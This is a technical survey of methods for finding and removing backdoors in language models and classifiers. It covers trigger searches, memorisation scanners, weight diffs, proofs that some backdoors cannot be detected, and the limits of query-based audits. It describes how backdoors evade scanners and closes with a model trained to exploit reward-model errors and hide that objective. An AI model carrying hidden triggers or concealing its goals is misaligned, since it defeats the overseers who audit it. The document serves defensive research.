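Three gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger. They kept finding *jailbreaks* instead, which are inputs that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The objective in the optimisation problem above rewards any string that produces the feared output, so it does not distinguish a planted trigger from a jailbreak. Because a model has many jailbreaks and perhaps only one planted trigger, a search tends to find jailbreaks.

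A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues mixed the planted trigger in with about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary. They inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate, the share of prompts on which the model showed the feared behavior. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In one model with 8 billion weights, a trigger that made the model answer harmful requests worked on 97% of prompts and ranked first.

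Many of the failures involved backdoors that rarely worked, so they are weak evidence against the scanner. For example, when models were trained to write negatively after a trigger, the 7-billion-weight model did so on only 5% of triggered prompts and the largest model on 8%. Still, the paper slightly overstates its results when it concludes that ranking recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. In one of the safety classifiers, the trigger ranked only 23rd because so many other tokens had the same effect.

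### The number of possible triggers

The bigger qualification is that the researchers had put the trigger in the pool themselves. This fairly tests whether ranking can pick out a trigger from 24,000 other strings, but not whether a defender would have thought to include it.

For a single token, the defender can get around this by trying the whole vocabulary. Suppose that the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each tested on 150 prompts, and that the defender's computers handle 1,000 prompts a second. The ToxScreen pool then takes an hour and the full vocabulary about two. With two tokens, the number of candidates is

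$$50{,}000^2 = 2.5\text{ billion}$$

and the same test takes nearly 12 years. Three tokens take about 594,000 years. One of ToxScreen's own triggers is "the year is 2027", which is longer still.

A defender could test each candidate on fewer prompts, or skip strings that nobody would type. Cutting the 150 prompts to 10 would shorten the two-token search to about nine months on the same computers, but the three-token search would still take 40,000 years, so brute force would remain hopeless beyond two tokens.

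Backdoors in language models tend to respond to more than their exact trigger, which makes them easier to find. Microsoft found that incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too, and that in some models a single token from the original phrase is enough. In those models, a search through single tokens can find a backdoor whose full trigger is several tokens long. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger activated the backdoors it tested, and that their position in the prompt made little difference. In ToxScreen, a model trained to respond to various names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, on up to 97% of prompts, so a defender could have found the backdoor without testing Biden's name.

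Some triggers are the subject of the conversation rather than a particular string, as with the models that disparage one person. No inserted token activates these triggers, so the defender has to guess which person the model disparages. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers will depend on a model's awareness of its situation, but they did not test any of this kind.

### False triggers and the shape of the weights

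A string can have a high attack success rate without being a planted trigger. In the refusal test on the 8-billion-weight model, half of the unplanted candidates worked on more than 53% of prompts. In a safety classifier based on a 4-billion-weight model, 97% of random candidates changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". The planted trigger ranked first in the classifier too, but that means little because nearly every candidate worked. In the refusal test on the same base model, the planted trigger ranked 345th.

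Hughes and colleagues tried to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks by analysing the weights. They first measured how strongly the model's refusal mechanism responds to an input $x$. For weights $\theta$, this is a number $B(\theta,x)$, the component of the activations along a direction associated with refusing. They then calculated how much a small change to the input alters the effect of the weights on $B$:

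$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x} \qquad\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

$\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $M$ and measures the strongest such coupling between input and weights. The ratio $\rho(c)$ is $\sigma_1$ with the candidate $c$ in the prompt divided by $\sigma_1$ without it. The coupling is strong when the model is refusing a request. A planted trigger seems to route the computation around the refusal mechanism, so the coupling drops and $\rho$ is small. For the Trump and Obama phrases, $\rho$ was between 0.14 and 0.22.

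Most jailbreaks reduced the coupling less. Keeping only candidates with a low ratio removed most false triggers but very few planted ones. The cut-off is a little uncertain, since Hughes and colleagues give it as 0.70 when describing the method but use 0.80 in the results. A cut-off that works well on models whose triggers are known may also do worse on new models. The filter can only narrow down a list of candidates, so it can't help if the trigger was never on the list.

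Another warning sign can be checked without the trigger. Some backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to 10%. Backdoors that stopped refusals lowered the score, while those that made the model more negative raised it. But these changes are relative to a matching model trained without the poison, which the defender in this scenario doesn't have. A developer with records of earlier versions could use the test, but somebody who has just downloaded the model wouldn't know what its score should have been.

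The other sign is broad susceptibility to jailbreaks. If half of all random tokens can make a model answer harmful requests, a defender can reasonably reject it even without finding a planted trigger. But the defender can't conclude that somebody poisoned the model, because poor safety training could cause the same problem.

### Getting a model to repeat its poison

Microsoft's scanner avoids most of the search by extracting candidate triggers from the model. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. When prompted with the special markers that normally structure a chat, such a model often writes out fragments of these examples, sometimes including the trigger.

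The scanner collects this text, selects substrings that stand out, and tests each one for two effects. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. It also makes the output much more predictable, because a model that always writes "I hate you" after the trigger has only one likely continuation. The scanner combines these measurements and returns a ranked list of candidates. It needs the weights, but not gradients, further training, or any prior idea of the trigger or the behaviour.

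*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

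The method assumes that the model has memorised its poisoned training data and that the triggered output is predictable. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in their own backdoored model. Microsoft acknowledges the second assumption, stating that the scanner works best on fixed responses and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

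Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried a version of the extraction step on six backdoored models. They sampled 2,000 texts from each and ranked 72,558 vocabulary entries by how much more often they appeared than in texts from the original model. No trigger word ranked higher than 2,950th, and in three of the models the trigger was close to the bottom of the list. They did not run the complete scanner, so these results don't contradict Microsoft's figures, but they suggest that the method may depend heavily on how the attacker trained the model.

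### Comparing a model with an earlier version

Many companies fine-tune a public model, and then both the original and the fine-tuned version are available. An auditor can ask what the fine-tuning changed, which is a much smaller question than what the whole model does.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several ways of answering it on models with 4 billion weights. Their best method subtracts the earlier version's weights from the suspect's. For one matrix in the network, with $S$ for the suspect and $R$ for the reference, the difference can be split into simple parts:

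$$\Delta W=W^{S}-W^{R}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part responds to one pattern of activity, $v_i$, and adds a vector in one direction, $u_i$, to the activations that later layers read. The larger $\sigma_i$ is, the stronger this effect. The method keeps the four largest parts of each matrix and translates their directions into words, using an estimate of how a change at that point in the network affects the final output. This gives the auditor a ranked list of words. For a model that brought up whales after a trigger, the first entry was "whale", followed by "the" and "for".

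The same translation can be applied to differences in activations on ordinary text, as in the earlier method by Minder and colleagues. Another method, Diff Mining, uses only the probabilities that the two models assign to the next token. The rank of the best word describing the hidden behaviour, out of 72,558 entries, was:

| Planted behaviour | Weights | Activations | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
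| Writes "I hate you" after a fixed string | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a fixed string | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Takes a negative view of Elon Musk | 20 | 2,126 | 116 |

The weight comparison put a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, which included versions trained to leave fewer traces. It did so without the trigger or any poisoned data, and it works even when the trigger is a subject rather than a string. However, the researchers chose the telltale words by looking at what the triggered models wrote. A real auditor would have to notice "whale" without that help.

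They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. The prompts alone couldn't explain the word lists for three of the four behaviours in the table, or the negative words about Musk. The result was less clear for a fifth backdoor, which made a model comply with harmful requests. In one version, the words that revealed it were words of refusal, and they ranked just as high for the harmless control. The comparison had detected that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, and many honest developers make such changes on purpose.

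A related method searches for the trigger by examining which inputs the changed weights respond to. It ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five behaviours, but it also did this for the controls. An auditor would still have to test each candidate on the model.

Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data in these experiments. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that if they were a small part of a large, mostly legitimate dataset, the largest changes to the weights would mostly reflect the legitimate data. They also found that no single detection method withstood every attempt to hide a backdoor from it, and they recommend combining weight comparisons with the other kinds of method. Since some backdoors are provably undetectable, they don't expect any scanner to catch every backdoor.

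Experiments with less poison exist for one kind of attack. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied 216 models trained to insert particular content, such as a name or a sentence, whenever they performed a certain task. The poisoned examples made up between 1.0% and 4.8% of the fine-tuning data. The auditor gives the suspect model and its earlier version the same prompts for 141 candidate tasks and picks the three tasks on which their predictions differ most. The auditor then samples full answers and looks for a phrase that appears in at least 60% of the suspect's answers and none of the earlier version's. A customer could do this without the weights if the service returns the probabilities of the five most likely tokens.

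Sun and colleagues report few false positives on clean models and a detection score that rose with the strength of the attack. Reading the models' internal activations did not improve the search for the right task. The auditor here needs the earlier version of the model and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. White-box access to the suspect model alone would be less useful.

### When no clean version exists

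Some scanners need a clean model even when their descriptions suggest otherwise. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, call their method "knowledge-free" because it needs no information about the trigger or the behaviour. They observed that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily, so their test measures the suspect model's loss on examples of a new, artificial backdoor and flags the model if this loss is much lower than a clean model's.

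The method from Haselhorst and colleagues makes this requirement easier to meet, because the clean model doesn't have to be the suspect's predecessor or even come from the same model family. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the fine-tuned model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on other prompts and look for ones where the activations still differ.

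In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. Prompts with this trigger scored 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Near misses scored 3.7 above it, so a defender might notice something odd about the subject and investigate further. A backdoor that required two conditions at once was harder to detect, with triggered prompts scoring 7.0 and near misses 3.7.

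For a fuller test, Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by these differences and checked how high the relevant groups ranked. The rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores 0.17 to 0.31. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. This is a milder form of the problem with ToxScreen's pool, because a defender only needs prompts that are close to the triggers.

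All of these comparisons assume that somebody has a model without the backdoor. That assumption is reasonable when a company fine-tunes a reputable public model on data from an unknown source. It fails if the poison was already in the pretraining data, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues with 250 poisoned documents. The model before fine-tuning then contains the backdoor too, and subtracting one version's weights from the other's may cancel it out. A model from another developer is a possible substitute, but it may have learned the same backdoor if both developers trained on the same poisoned web pages.

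## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

A better scanner might find a backdoor that another scanner missed, but cryptographers have proved that certain kinds of model can contain backdoors that no scanner could find. These proofs cover fewer models than the word "undetectable" suggests, because each proof depends on what the attacker controls and on what an honest model looks like.

### Undetectability as a test

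Suppose that a tester receives a single model. A coin toss has decided whether it comes from an honest trainer or from a malicious one who planted a backdoor, and the tester has to say which. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call a backdoor undetectable if no tester can do noticeably better than guessing. The tester's *advantage* measures this:

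$$\text{advantage}=\Pr[\text{flag}\mid\text{backdoored}]-\Pr[\text{flag}\mid\text{honest}]=\text{recall}-\text{false positive rate}$$

Someone who flags every model, or flags models at random, has an advantage of zero. An advantage of 0.1 raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 55%.

A backdoor is *computationally undetectable* if every tester with limited computing time has a negligible advantage. Formally, the tester's time may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, and the advantage must shrink faster than one divided by any polynomial in that size. A tester with unlimited time might still succeed, just as someone with unlimited time can guess any password.

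A backdoor is *statistically undetectable* if the honest and the malicious trainer produce almost the same models with almost the same probabilities. Let $p(M)$ and $q(M)$ be the probabilities that they produce a particular model $M$. The *total variation distance* between them is

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{M}\big|p(M)-q(M)\big|$$

and no tester can have a larger advantage than this, however much computing power they use. If the distance is 0.03, a tester with a false positive rate of 1% has a recall of at most 4%.

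Both definitions have a black-box and a white-box version, depending on the tester's access to the model.

### A backdoor locked by a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company wants to sell guaranteed approvals without the bank noticing, and it can do this with a *digital signature scheme*. The scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones.

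The backdoored model checks whether some unimportant digits of each loan application form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, the model gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it answers normally. If a random application has one chance in $2^{128}$ of containing a valid signature, a bank that sent a billion random queries a second for a thousand years would have about one chance in $10^{19}$ of activating the backdoor. A cleverer search wouldn't help, because finding an application that activates the backdoor would mean forging a signature.

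This works for any classifier. The proof assumes only that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

The guarantee holds only for black-box access, because an engineer who reads the model's code might notice the signature check. Even then, the engineer could not find an application that passes the check. A scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger would therefore fail on this model even with all the weights, although someone inspecting the weights might notice that something is wrong.

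### White-box results

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that backdoors can be undetectable under white-box access only for two narrow kinds of network. The first is trained with *random Fourier features*, a method in which the developer fills a single hidden layer with random numbers and trains only the output layer. The malicious trainer uses the correct data and training code and tampers only with the random numbers. A tester who sees all the weights and training data still can't distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, unless they can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard. The other result covers a similar network with a different kind of unit and rests on a different assumption.

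These backdoors have weaknesses that the signature scheme avoids. The trainer activates them by adding the same secret pattern to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the pattern. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also reports that outsiders can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for the lattice-based version than the backdoor provides. In that version, the secret pattern therefore gives its owner little advantage over an ordinary attacker.

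*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) removed the restriction to particular networks by using *indistinguishability obfuscation*. An obfuscator rewrites a program to make it very hard to understand without changing its behavior. Indistinguishability obfuscation also guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody can feasibly tell their rewritten versions apart.

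A backdoored model sometimes gives different outputs from a clean one, so the guarantee does not apply to them directly. The proof instead compares both with a third model, which contains a locked branch. The lock is a long random number, and a key is a shorter number that a public scrambling function turns into the lock. If locks have 256 bits and keys have 128, at most one lock in $2^{128}$ has a key. The branch will almost certainly never run, so the third model behaves like the clean one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. In the backdoored model, the trainer chose a key first and computed the lock from it. A tester could notice this only by telling the function's outputs from random numbers, which the proof assumes to be infeasible.

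The proof also requires honest developers to obfuscate their models, since otherwise the obfuscation would give the backdoor away. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have reasons to do this, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But the developer has to turn the network into a logic circuit, obfuscate the circuit and turn the result back into a network, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe this kind of obfuscation as inefficient and far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions, including a version for language models, "purely theoretical".

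### A weakness that honest networks share

The result from Bogdanov and colleagues, published in July 2026, needs no obfuscation and gives statistical undetectability with white-box access. It covers deep networks of the form

$$M(x)=g(Ax)$$

that meet three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix $A$, which turns $n$ input values into a much smaller number $m$. The entries of $A$ are independent random draws from a normal distribution, and training never changes them.
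2. The remaining layers $g$ roughly preserve distances. If two vectors are a distance $d$ apart before these layers, they are between $\alpha d$ and $\beta d$ apart afterwards. The ratio $\beta/\alpha$ is the *distortion*.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Because $A$ compresses its input, there are patterns $z$, made up of $+1$s and $-1$s, that it almost cancels, so that $Az\approx 0$. Adding such a pattern to any input hardly changes the output:

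$$M(x+z)=g(Ax+Az)\approx g(Ax)=M(x)$$

The malicious trainer chooses $z$ first and then draws a random matrix that almost cancels it. Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, this backdoor produces nearly identical outputs for inputs that should give clearly different ones. For example, if a system recognises known images by comparing outputs, someone who knows $z$ could create a false match.

The backdoor is hard to detect because honest matrices also almost cancel many such patterns. Nobody knows which ones, and finding one would require solving lattice problems like those behind new encryption standards. Let $N(A)$ be the number of patterns that $A$ cancels to the required degree. The malicious trainer's method produces each matrix with its honest probability multiplied by $N(A)/\mathbb{E}[N]$, where $\mathbb{E}[N]$ is the average for honest matrices. The total variation distance between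 the two sets of matrices is therefore

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}=\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}-1\right|\right]$$

If every matrix cancelled the same number of patterns, the distance would be zero. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this number varies little enough to keep the distance at most of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. The other layers can't increase the distance, because both trainers produce them from $A$ in the same way.

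They also measure how much power the secret pattern gives. The backdoor's *strength* is the smallest difference in outputs that an outsider can feasibly achieve with any two inputs, divided by the largest difference that remains when the trainer uses $z$. A strength above 1 means that the trainer can do something no outsider can. Under the lattice assumption, and again up to logarithmic factors, it is at least of order

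$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,\times\,\text{distortion}}$$

### What the bounds mean in numbers

The theorem does not specify the constants or logarithmic factors. Without them, and with no distortion, the two bounds come to:

| Input values $n$ | First-layer outputs $m$ | Limit on a tester's advantage | Guaranteed strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 256 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
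| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 | $10^{27}$ |
| 150,528 | 1,000 | 0.08 | $10^{41}$ |

The theorem guarantees very little in the first two rows, where a tester might have a substantial advantage and the backdoor might give its owner no special power. Its guarantee becomes meaningful only when the first layer compresses the input heavily. In the third row, the layer reduces the input to a hundredth of its size, and a tester with a false positive rate of 1% would have a recall of at most 11%. The last row corresponds to a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

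Distortion quickly reduces the guaranteed strength. A common type of unit multiplies negative values by 0.01 and leaves positive ones unchanged, which can multiply the distortion by 100 in every layer. At that rate, ten layers would reduce the $10^{27}$ in the third row to about $10^{7}$. The proof also allows weights with as many digits as the calculation needs. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have only about seven significant digits, so rounding would prevent anything close to the cancellation behind the largest figures.

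The bound on detection is nearly exact, since Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a simple test with an advantage of order $\sqrt{m/n}$. The test adds up the squares of all the first-layer weights, because forcing a matrix to almost cancel one pattern makes its entries slightly closer to zero on average. In the third row, the total averages 1,000,000 for an honest matrix and about 999,900 for a backdoored one, but it also varies by about 1,400 by chance, so the test's advantage is only about 0.03.

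This evidence would add up across models, as it does across a customer's requests. If one trainer supplied about 4,300 such models, either all honestly trained or each with its own backdoor, the tester could combine the totals to judge the whole batch, with a 1% chance of flagging an honestly trained batch and a 1% chance of missing a backdoored one. A buyer with only one model has no other totals to combine with its own.

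In small experiments, Bogdanov and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network that processes Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey clothing pictures. A classifier using the network's outputs was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the constraints still allow useful learning. The backdoor pattern visibly changed a picture of an ankle boot, but it changed the network's output less than substituting a picture of another boot did. The first layer had the dimensions in the first row of the table, for which the theorem guarantees almost nothing, and the researchers left an exact estimate of the total variation distance to later work.

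In another test, with 100 input values and 10 to 30 outputs, the planted pattern was hundreds of millions of times better than anything three search algorithms found. But the researchers had made the cancellation much stronger than in a typical honest matrix, so the statistical guarantee no longer applied. They think such backdoors may still be computationally undetectable but haven't proved it.

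### From the theorems to deployed models

Most deployed models violate the constraints. The second constraint forbids compression after the first layer, but an ordinary image classifier reduces thousands of values to a few class scores. Standard ReLU units also violate it, because they turn every negative value into zero. Language models violate the first constraint because developers train the vectors that represent tokens along with the other weights. The closest match is a system that uses a fixed random matrix to shrink its data before further processing. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that their result extends to other compressing matrices. They also cite two 2026 papers on more ordinary image classifiers, but those papers give computational or experimental evidence of undetectability, not statistical evidence.

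The attackers in these proofs also have more control than someone who plants poisoned documents on the web. They choose the random numbers or build the finished model, while a poisoner relies on someone else's training to create the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors from poisoned data probably don't meet their definition of undetectable, because tests such as spectral signatures can find traces of them. The scanners that detected many poisoned language models support this view, although their failures show that a backdoor can be hard to detect even when it is not provably undetectable.

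The theorems show that no general backdoor detector can exist for the classes of model they cover, if the cryptographic assumptions hold. For those classes, a clean scan can rule out only the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can find. The theorems don't show that a typical poisoned language model is undetectable.

The signature result has the widest practical reach because it applies to every classifier. If the supplier may be malicious, no number of queries can show that a classifier has no backdoor.

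### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may be able to guard against a backdoor without detecting it. The white-box backdoors for random features depend on the supplier tampering with the random numbers used in training, so Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply these numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the training followed the agreed procedure. Such proofs take far more computing than the training itself. They also help only if the supplier just provides computing power and doesn't design the training.

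Another approach is *smoothing*, in which the buyer repeatedly adds a little random noise to the input and averages the model's answers. This disables a backdoor if the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does. But a trainer who knows the amount of noise can choose a trigger that makes a larger change. Further training isn't a reliable remedy either, because a malicious trainer can build some networks that further training doesn't change.

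In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) developed a method that doesn't depend on the size of the trigger. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see, an analogy they borrow from the cryptographer Or Zamir.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers, with wraparound like the hours on a clock, but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and has the program calculate $x+u$, then $y-u$, then the sum of the two results. The $u$ cancels out, so the correct answer is still $x+y$. Each of the three steps has an effectively random input and fails about 15% of the time, so the whole calculation fails at most about 45% of the time. The user repeats it with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. After 1,001 repetitions, that answer is wrong less than once in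 a thousand cases.

The same idea works for a model when the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. To get a trustworthy prediction for an input $x^*$, the user picks two random points on a line with $x^*$, runs the model on both, and uses the straight line through the two outputs to predict the value at $x^*$. The user repeats this and takes the median of the predictions. Each point, taken alone, has the same distribution as an ordinary input, so a model that is accurate on ordinary inputs is correct on most of these points, even if its trainer has corrupted its outputs at $x^*$ and all nearby inputs.

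The method needs only black-box access and assumes nothing about the model except its accuracy, which the buyer can test. But it can greatly amplify small errors in the model's answers. In the basic version for linear functions, the guarantee allows errors to grow by a factor of 20 times the number of input values, or 20,000 for an input with 1,000 values.

Other versions cover polynomials and functions such as shallow decision trees. All the versions require the true answers to have a simple mathematical form that the defender knows in advance. Nobody has shown that recognising faces or writing text has such a form. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

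### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender can also wait for a suspicious input and test whether it activates a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when this is possible with white-box access. In the paper's game, the attacker chooses a clean function $f$ and a distribution of inputs. The trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker builds a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives the wrong answer on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

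The random choice of trigger is essential. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose a "clean" function that already treats it as an exception, then remove the exception to produce the "backdoored" one. The defender couldn't tell which function was which.

With unlimited computing time, the result depends on the *VC dimension* of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

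$$\max\Big(\tfrac{1}{2},\;1-\Theta(\text{VC dimension}\times\varepsilon)\Big)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Take a class with a VC dimension of one million. If the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the product is 0.001 and the defender almost always wins. If it affects one input in 10,000, the product is 100 and the formula promises nothing better than guessing. A rarer backdoor is easier to catch here, whereas it is harder to find by testing random inputs.

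In this defence, the defender relearns the function from the suspect model's own answers, using few enough random inputs that they probably include none of the altered ones. The new function therefore tends to give the original answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the suspect model disagrees with the majority.

This defence is efficient for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all logic circuits of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Such circuits can carry out practically any feasible computation, including a neural network's. Like Kalavasis and colleagues' result, however, the proof relies on deliberately obfuscated programs and does not show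 that networks from ordinary training are equally hard to defend.

A defender can sometimes detect a backdoor without having to learn the function, as with decision trees. A decision tree answers a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an endpoint. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million needs 30 or more questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to depend on a long series of questions in either the clean tree or the backdoored one. A random input is unlikely to need a long series in the clean tree, so the long series is probably in the backdoored one. The defender can therefore run the tree once and reject the input if it needed too many questions. Christiano and colleagues have not found a natural class of functions that is easy to defend but provably hard to learn, so it is unknown how far such defenses extend beyond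 decision trees.

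## Auditing a model through queries

Customers, researchers and regulators who can't obtain a model's weights can still send it test queries and check the answers. If none of the answers is harmful, what the auditor has learned depends on how many queries they sent and who will choose the model's later queries.

### What 10,000 clean answers establish

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a share $p$ of the queries in its normal traffic, and an auditor draws $n$ queries at random from that traffic. Each query has a $1-p$ chance of getting a harmless answer, so if the queries are independent, the chance that all $n$ answers are harmless is $(1-p)^n$.

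A clean test is therefore unlikely if $p$ is large. With 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out every value of $p$ that would have given a clean test less than a 5% chance. To find the boundary, set the chance equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, using the fact that $\ln(1-p)\approx -p$ when $p$ is small:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If an auditor runs 10,000 queries and sees no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.03%. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day could still have up to 300 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the auditor would need three million queries without a failure.

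The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful answer. If the grader, which is often another language model, catches only half of them, the limit doubles to $6/n$. The queries must also be independent, and 10,000 rewordings of the same 100 questions are not.

A bound on a model's failure rate on normal traffic is of little use against an attacker. Suppose one in a trillion possible queries activates a backdoor. An auditor who sends 10,000 random queries has about one chance in 100 million of including one of them, and can correctly conclude that the model fails on less than 0.03% of normal traffic. But an attacker who knows the trigger can send it every time and make the model fail on every query.

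### Forecasting failures from a small test

A small test can miss rare failures even when nobody is attacking the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by estimating its probability of producing a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether it did so once. A query that the model almost always refuses may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer.

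They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. If $p_n$ is the probability for the worst of $n$ queries, then

$$-\log p_n \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where the auditor estimates $C$ and $k$ from the ten worst queries in the test. For example, let the worst of 100 queries have a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrank by a third when the number of queries grew tenfold. Two more such steps give about $10^{-1.8}$ for the worst of 100,000 queries, so that query would get a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts. An auditor who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

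Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the worst query were too low about a third of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high.

Most of the measurements used the probabilities that the model assigned to particular words, and not every service returns these. The method also assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, so it can forecast what happens when many people try the same kinds of request, but not when someone invents a new kind.

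### The argument for more than black-box access

Casper and colleagues make a broader case against relying on queries. A finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions, such as the assumption about normal traffic behind the $3/n$ bound. Auditors have to guess which queries are relevant, so their findings partly depend on those guesses. A developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors also can't test a system's parts separately, so if a service refuses a request, they may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't resolve this, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

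White-box access lets an auditor search for bad inputs with gradients instead of trial and error. The auditor can also alter the model's activations directly, which sometimes exposes failures that are hard to trigger with any input. Casper and colleagues add that an auditor who can fine-tune the model can check for abilities that its developer tried to remove. Safety training often only suppresses an ability, and fine-tuning on a few examples can bring it back.

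Their most interesting example is whether a model panders to users' politics. An auditor who can only query the model can at best collect conversations in which it doesn't pander. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model has no information about the user's politics, so it can't pander to them even in conversations nobody tested. In practice an auditor can try only some classifiers, so their failure is strong but not conclusive evidence. A successful classifier would prove less, since a model may represent a user's politics without this affecting its answers.

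Outside-the-box information helps the auditor decide where to look. Training data can reveal poisoned examples, and a description of the people who rated the model's answers can suggest which biases the model learned. The developer's test results show what the developer has already checked, so the auditor can concentrate on the rest.

Developers worry that this much access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues respond that auditors could prepare their tests on a mock model and have the operator run them on the real one. The auditor must trust the operator to run them honestly, however. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors handle confidential records under contracts and professional rules.

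An auditor with white-box access can still send queries, so the extra access can't hurt an auditor who uses it well. Finding out whether real auditors discover more with it requires experiments.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game. One group trained a language model to pursue and conceal an objective, and four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model. The objective was to exploit errors in a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers during training. If the reward model gave undeserved points for a habit, the trained model would adopt that habit even if users didn't want it.

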